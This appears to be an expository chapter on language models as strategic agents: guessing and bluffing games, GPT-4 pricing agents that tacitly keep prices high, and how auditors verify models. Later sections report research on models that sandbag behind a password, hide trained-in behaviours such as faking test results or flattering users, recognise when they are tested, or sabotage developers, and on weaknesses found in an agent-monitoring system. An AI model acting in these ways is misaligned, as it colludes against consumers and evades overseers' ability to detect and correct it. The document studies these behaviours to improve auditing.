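A low guess in the guessing game can come from a player who can't reason further or from one who thinks the others won't. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tried to separate these explanations in eight models from 2025. They first told the models how deeply the opponent reasons and checked whether the models gave the best reply. They then withheld this information, so the models had to form their own beliefs.

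Most models could reply correctly to opponents at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did better than the others. In the guessing game, many errors were arithmetic mistakes. When the models chose their own depth, they usually stopped at level 3 or 4, although several had just shown they could go further.

The models' depth of reasoning also changed with the description of the opponent. o3's typical guess was at level 2 against a human but at the equilibrium against another language model. DeepSeek R1's was at level 2 against a human, at level 3 against a language model, and at the equilibrium against an expert. All eight models chose the equilibrium against copies of themselves. A fixed limit on reasoning can't explain these changes, so at least some of the low-level guesses must depend on the models' beliefs about their opponents.

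It is less clear that the low guesses were good. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli say they focus on two-player games, and the guessing game is very different with two players. With any factor below 1, the target is below the midpoint of the two guesses, so the lower guess wins. Choosing 0 is then a dominant strategy, whatever the opponent believes. If the prompts described a single opponent, stopping at level 2 against a human was a mistake, perhaps carried over from the familiar version with many players.

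To guard against recall, the researchers also used a matrix game with no story and six actions for each player. But a player's choice in this game doesn't always identify their level. If the column player starts with action K, the best replies are B, O, E, M, and A, and then alternate between M and A. A row player therefore chooses A at both level 5 and level 7. Row A also contains the largest payoff in the matrix, so a model could choose it without considering the other player.

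The evidence about beliefs comes partly from the models' stated reasoning, and Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli acknowledge that their method depends on that reasoning being faithful. They found that asking for the reasoning changed the models' apparent depth only slightly, but this doesn't show that the reasoning was accurate.

### A simpler explanation for bluffing

A theory can fit a model's choices fairly well and still be no better than a much simpler description. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this with the corrected data from their bluffing game, using the rounds in which a player held a 1, 2 or 3 and had to decide whether to bluff. They fitted each theory to 70% of the games, used it to predict the other 30%, and repeated this with five different splits.

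The simplest candidate was a single bluffing rate for each model, the same for every number and every round. The table compares it with a constant rate of 2/3, the average rate at equilibrium, and with a logit quantal response model. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a candidate assigned to the language model's choice. Scores closer to zero are better, and assigning 50% to each choice scores −0.693.

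| Model | One fitted rate | Constant 2/3 | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |

For all five models with reliable data, the fitted rate predicted the choices at least as well as every equilibrium and quantal response candidate. The constant 2/3 did about as well for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, whose own rates happened to be close to it. The full equilibrium strategy, which specifies when to bluff with each number, did far worse, matching only 29% to 56% of the models' decisions.

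The comparison shows that "bluffs about 70% of the time" explains Claude Haiku's choices without reference to payoffs or opponents. A researcher who tested only the constant 2/3 could have concluded instead that the model was playing roughly the equilibrium strategy.

The result is weaker evidence against quantal response in general. The fits used a payoff formula left over from the first release, which doesn't match the game the models played. They also assumed fixed rules for what players believe about their opponents. A version with the right payoffs might fit better. The fitted rate doesn't describe how the models decide either, since Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, which no constant rate can explain.

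### Pricing agents and the law

Under US antitrust law, whether a high price is legal can depend on why the seller chose it. The law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it doesn't forbid a seller to charge a high price it chose independently. If two companies let language models set their prices and both prices stay high, regulators will want to know why. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told an antitrust conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

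In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied this situation in a simulated market. Two agents run by GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both agents' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

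If each unit costs 1 to supply, the demand formula gives a single-period equilibrium price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns about 22. If both sellers charge about 1.92, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns about 34. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41 in that period. Sellers who understand this will keep prices high only if they have a reason not to undercut each other, such as fear of retaliation.

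Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and the agents charged more than the equilibrium price under both. The first prompt repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The second included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were substantially higher with the first prompt, and the sellers' total profit was close to the maximum. When asked, the agents consistently answered that lower prices increase sales, so ignorance of this effect is unlikely to explain the higher prices.

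When one agent lowered its price by 1 unit, the other's next price was about 0.10 units lower on average with the profit-focused prompt and 0.02 units lower with the other prompt. Each agent's price also depended on its own previous price, so a change tended to last for several periods. This pattern is some evidence of retaliation, in which agents punish price cuts and reward increases. It also fits an agent that partly copies its competitor's price because it takes that price as a sign of what customers will pay.

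Fish and colleagues therefore examined the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit-focused prompt.

To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers returned each simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the markup at the joint-profit price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain both results, because the researchers deleted them in both experiments and prices moved in opposite directions.

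This is better evidence than choices alone, because the researchers changed the plan and kept the market history fixed. It shows that a plan to avoid price wars can raise prices. It is uncertain how much of the original high pricing such a plan explains. The increase is less than a tenth of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92, and fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned a price war. The planted sentences had a smaller effect on agents with the profit-focused prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing it down, but their prices may also have had less room to rise.

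Even a complete account of the plans might not settle the legal question, because two agents that separately decide to avoid a price war haven't exchanged any promises. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, to cover any case where learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without human design. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In October 2024, ChatGPT assured them that it wouldn't lead a seller into a cartel, and a merchant could reasonably have believed it.

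They report similar results in repeated first-price auctions, where bidders gain by keeping their bids low. The reason for a low bid is ambiguous here too, because a bidder should bid less than the item is worth to it even when it acts alone. A tester therefore has to show that bids are lower than competition would make them, and then explain why.

The high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, at a high reasoning setting. The experiments with planted sentences used the original GPT-4 simulations, so they don't show whether reasoning about price wars also leads the newer model to set high prices. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Investigators in such a case would have the messages as well as the prices.

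## What overseers can verify from outside, and what access to the internals adds

An overseer can often check whether a model's answer is right even if nobody can tell how the model decided on it. For many problems in game theory, checking takes little work and doesn't require trusting the model.

### Checking an answer

Consider this zero-sum game, with payoffs to the row player.

| | Left | Right |
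|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −3 | 4 |

Suppose a model proposes that the row player choose Top 70% of the time and the column player choose Left half the time. Against the column player's mix, Top earns an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and Bottom earns (−3 + 4)/2 = 0.5. Against the row player's mix, the column player loses an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 with Left and 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 with Right. Neither player can gain by switching, so exploitability is zero and the proposal is an equilibrium. An overseer can check this without solving the game or knowing how the model solved it. A 5×5 matrix needs ten such averages, which a spreadsheet can compute.

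Small errors in the payoffs have only a small effect on the check. Nie and colleagues prove that if every payoff is wrong by at most d, the exploitability is wrong by at most 2d. Comparing the model's answer with a solver's is less reliable, because a tiny change in the payoffs can change the solver's answer a lot. In matching pennies played for a thousandth of a cent, the only equilibrium is an even mix of heads and tails. If the stakes are zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and a solver may return "always heads".

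Since models often fail to randomise, the overseer can take the model's probabilities and draw the action with a random-number generator.

An overseer can check a bid in a second-price auction knowing only the payment rule and the buyer's value, because bidding that value is optimal whatever the rivals bid. If the overseer checks each bid before submitting it, a model that recalled the right answer is as useful as one that worked it out. How the model reached its answer matters when later answers will go unchecked.

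### Where checking fails

Some games are too large for an overseer to compute a model's exploitability. The calculation requires a complete strategy and the best reply to it, but a model in a card game usually gives one move at a time. Even with a complete strategy, finding the best reply can mean working through every position in the game. An overseer can instead test the model against strong opponents. If one of them wins half a chip per deal, averaged over both seats, the model's strategy gives away at least that much per deal. A better opponent might still beat the model even if none of those tested do.

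Other problems have no agreed payoffs, and no calculation can settle which payoffs the model should use. In the *GT-HarmBench* story about autonomous weapons, defecting is the dominant action under the stated payoffs, but a government might not want its adviser to recommend an arms race.

Games with several equilibria pose a different difficulty. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A model that keeps left has chosen well only if the other driver does the same, so an overseer can't grade its choice without knowing the other driver's. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

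### What 600 correct answers prove

An overseer who can't check every answer in use can test the model beforehand. Suppose it bids in 600 second-price auctions and makes no mistakes. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the model makes mistakes at a rate e, independently in each trial, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − e)⁶⁰⁰

If a model's error rate is e, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. For 600 trials, this chance is 5% when e is about 0.5%. A model with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in 600 trials more than 95% of the time, so 0.5% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 600 error-free trials. For any large number of error-free trials n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. At an error rate of 0.5%,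 an agent that bids a million times a year could make 5,000 mistakes annually.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated problems violate that assumption. Suppose the 600 trials consist of 60 problems, each asked ten times. If the model always gives the same answer to the same problem, the repeats add nothing. The tester has 60 independent results and a bound of about 5%. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

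n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of repeats and r measures how strongly the results of repeats go together, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and r = 0.5, 600 trials are worth about 109, and the bound is 2.7%. A test without errors can't show what r is, since all the results are the same. A cautious tester will therefore count each distinct problem once.

About 40% of the plans for second-price auctions that Zhu and colleagues collected from older models were duplicates. If a tester discarded that share of 600 error-free trials, 360 would remain, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise to 0.8%.

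The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, however many trials there are. Testing more auctions with the standard wording wouldn't have revealed Claude Sonnet 5's trouble with the reworded second-price rule. If 2% of the auctions in actual use had the new wording and the model failed in all of them, its error rate in use would be at least 2%. That wouldn't contradict a bound of 0.5% from the test, because the test contained no auctions with that wording.

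### Rare conditions

A test can also miss, by chance, a condition that it could have included. If the model misreads a wording that appears in one of every 1,000 possible test prompts, a random sample of 600 prompts has a 55% chance of not including that wording.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves theorems about this problem for a model that behaves safely except under a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. Let m be the number of tests and ε the chance that each test meets the condition. If m × ε is around 1 or less, a tester can't reliably distinguish this model from a safe one by its outputs alone. In the worst case, a tester who draws prompts at random will misjudge the expected harm by at least 5/24 of δL on average, where δ is how often the condition occurs in use and L is the extra harm it causes. For example, if the condition arises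 in 10% of auctions and costs the buyer $30 each time, the expected cost is $3 per auction, and the tester's average error in the worst case is at least 62 cents.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't remove the barrier, because the tester still doesn't know what to look for. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can even contain a condition that nobody could find in a reasonable time without a secret key.

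In the theorems, access to the internals overcomes these limits only if the tester has a **probe**, a small program that reads the hidden condition from the model's activations. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the probe's quality, so a probe half as good needs four times as many. This assumes that a probe for the unknown condition exists and works, which is much of what an auditor would need to establish. The limits on black-box testing are also worst-case results. They prove that some models would defeat such tests, but not that today's models do.

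### Models that recognise tests

No test can sample how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. If the model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave differently in use, and the bound on its error rate from error-free trials doesn't account for that difference.

Models have been able to recognise some tests for years. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and often identify their purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise tests. Its software also measures how easily models can identify a particular benchmark as a test.

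*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment. The model frequently wrote that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model will probably recognise a prompt containing only a matrix of random integers as a test, but that may not affect how well it calculates. Recognition is a bigger problem in a simulated market, where the tester wants to know whether a pricing agent would keep prices high when nobody seemed to be watching.

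### Two positions on access

The debate over how much auditors should see is older than most of this evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access, which the table applies to a bidding agent.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What an auditor of a bidding agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen prompts | Vary the values, payment rule and wording, and check the bids |
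| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Read the probability of each bid instead of sampling many |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, without copying its weights | Look for the payment rule in the activations, alter them, or train the model further |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Run the same analyses on the auditor's own machines |
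| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Search the training data for auction problems and their solutions |

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient because a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a bidding product never bids more than the buyer's value, they can't tell whether the model understands the rule or a filter is lowering its bids. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

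With access to a model's internals, an auditor can search for failures by calculating which changes to an input would most affect the output. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need more access when an audit calls for more scrutiny, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had.

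Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum and list several advantages. The evidence can be clearly attributed to the system. If an agent bids $20 in response to a known prompt, nobody can dispute that it made that bid, whereas a pattern in its activations needs interpretation. The same test can be used on different models and after a model is updated. It is cheap enough to repeat, can cover situations that haven't yet occurred, and doesn't expose trade secrets.

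Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so some audits need more than black-box access. To decide how much access an audit needs, they treat it as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it.

How much testing a developer must do depends on what the law presumes. If the law presumed that a bidding agent makes mistakes at least 0.5% of the time, 600 independent error-free trials would be just enough to overturn the presumption at the usual 5% significance level. If the law instead presumed that the agent was reliable, the developer would need no trials, and the auditor would have to find the mistakes.

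Neither paper treats black-box access as enough for every purpose, but they disagree about how much more access should be routine. Cen and Alur think full access to the way a model was built is often unnecessary, because an audit that must work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Their case is stronger for checking whether an agent bids correctly, while Casper and colleagues have the better case for finding out why a pricing agent keeps its prices high or whether a model is hiding something.

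### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can compare kinds of access by giving a model a hidden property and asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) applies this method to **sandbagging**, in which a model hides what it can do. For example, a model might deliberately play a card game badly in a test but play it well in use.

A team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. Any of the five could also have harmless quirks. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

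In the first phase, this team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception to the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, finding one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

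The probes did better than black-box methods, but they raised false alarms and gave results the team found hard to trust. Further training was the most useful method, though it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example of a test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

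Taylor and colleagues tested too few models, with only one team of auditors, to give reliable detection rates. They also trained the sandbagging in directly, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises in ordinary training.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

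| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but they require the auditor to bypass the usual format of user and assistant turns, which a chat window doesn't allow. An ordinary customer may not have that much control over the input.

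Tools that read or altered the activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on those most strongly trained not to confess. Altering activations to increase honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

This may be partly because the auditor was fairly weak. In one case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool that examines the model's internals found features related to programming-problem formats, which was a direct clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the behaviour. A better auditor might have used the clue. The benchmark also contains no models without a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure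 how often the auditor would report one that isn't there.

Audits work much better when a model isn't concealing anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor found all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Across these experiments, concealment seems to matter more than the kind of access.

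In all these experiments, the hidden property was a behavior that the right prompt could bring out. None tested whether auditors could tell apart two models that gave the same answers by different methods. For game theory, researchers could train one model to calculate equilibria and another to recall them, then test whether auditors with access to the internals could tell which was which.

### Strategic information in the activations

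Early studies of the internals have checked what strategic information they contain. Ferraz and colleagues trained probes on the last-layer activations of each of their four open models and tested the probes on new two-by-two games. They scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The probes could decode the player's own incentive in all four models, and the model's choice with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.87. They couldn't decode the opponent's incentive better than chance. This fits how the three older models tend to play. They act as if the opponent chose at random, which doesn't require using the opponent's payoffs.

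The same result is harder to interpret for GPT-OSS, the reasoning model. It played almost perfectly even in games that require a player to anticipate the opponent, so it must have used the opponent's payoffs at some point. But Ferraz and colleagues recorded its activations only after it had finished reasoning, when it had settled on a choice and may no longer have needed those payoffs. The failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find them where and when the researchers looked.

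*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's answers with estimates that probes make from its activations. Both cover the opponent's strategy, the opponent's secret card (a number from 1 to 20) and the equilibrium strategies. If a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, the activations seem to contain information that the answers leave out. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the probes for the task but didn't train the model to report this information. Some of what a probe appears to find in the activations may come from the probe's own training.

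Access to a model's internals can also help test whether its stated reasoning is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the activations at each stage of a model's reasoning into the words those activations made it more likely to produce later. They trained a classifier on examples labelled faithful or unfaithful. In faithful reasoning, the translated words stayed close to the details of the problem and showed more signs of checking towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, those details faded early, and words associated with explaining and reporting became dominant.

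The classifier averaged 75% accuracy for Qwen3 and 74% for Llama 3.1 across five datasets. Faithful and unfaithful cases counted equally, so guessing would score 50%. A language model judging from Qwen3's written reasoning alone averaged about 58%.

This is a real gain from access to the internals, but the detector would still be unreliable in use. Suppose it is right 74% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful explanations, and 100 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful. It would correctly flag 74 of the unfaithful explanations and wrongly flag 234 of the 900 faithful ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

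### Information that a model doesn't use

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, gives two reasons. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and later layers may not use the information. In the auction, a probe for "second-price rule" might detect only the words "second-highest". The probe would then fail on the reworded rule, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, but its result on the original wording would look like evidence that the model understood the rule.

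The usual remedy is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this after splitting the activations into many separate features. It identifies the features that a probe relied on most and those that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False", then alters each set directly. Many of the probe's features indicated the behaviour without causing it.

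*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes can mislead in both directions about which activations a model uses. In image models that count objects, probes could read the count from certain activations in the last layer, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. Replacing activations in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

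The second result shows why altering activations can also mislead. If changing one part of the model moves a bid from $20 to $30, the tester knows that this part affects the bid, but not whether it holds the payment rule or only passes along a signal that another part needs. To establish that the model compares payoffs, the tester would need to find the payoffs in its activations, change one of them, and check that the bid moves by the amount expected if the model were comparing payoffs. The same should hold under several payment rules and wordings. This would be much stronger evidence than a correct bid, because it would connect the answer to the steps that produced it.

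### Access that outside evaluators have now

Most companies that use a bidding agent can do little more than send it prompts. A few outside organisations have recently gained much more access to frontier models, mainly to check whether the models might act against their developers' wishes.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. Access to documents has also been useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem, which prompting the model could not have revealed, was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

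In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The lack of architectural details could matter for interpretability, since researchers need to know something about a model's layers to analyse its activations.

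Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

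OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, versions of a model saved during training and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse models during training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its developers' control. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its access, which is what Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024.

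OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Outside access has still produced findings that a developer might not have volunteered. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents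 for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model without the provider's invitation, either when the provider's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses access.
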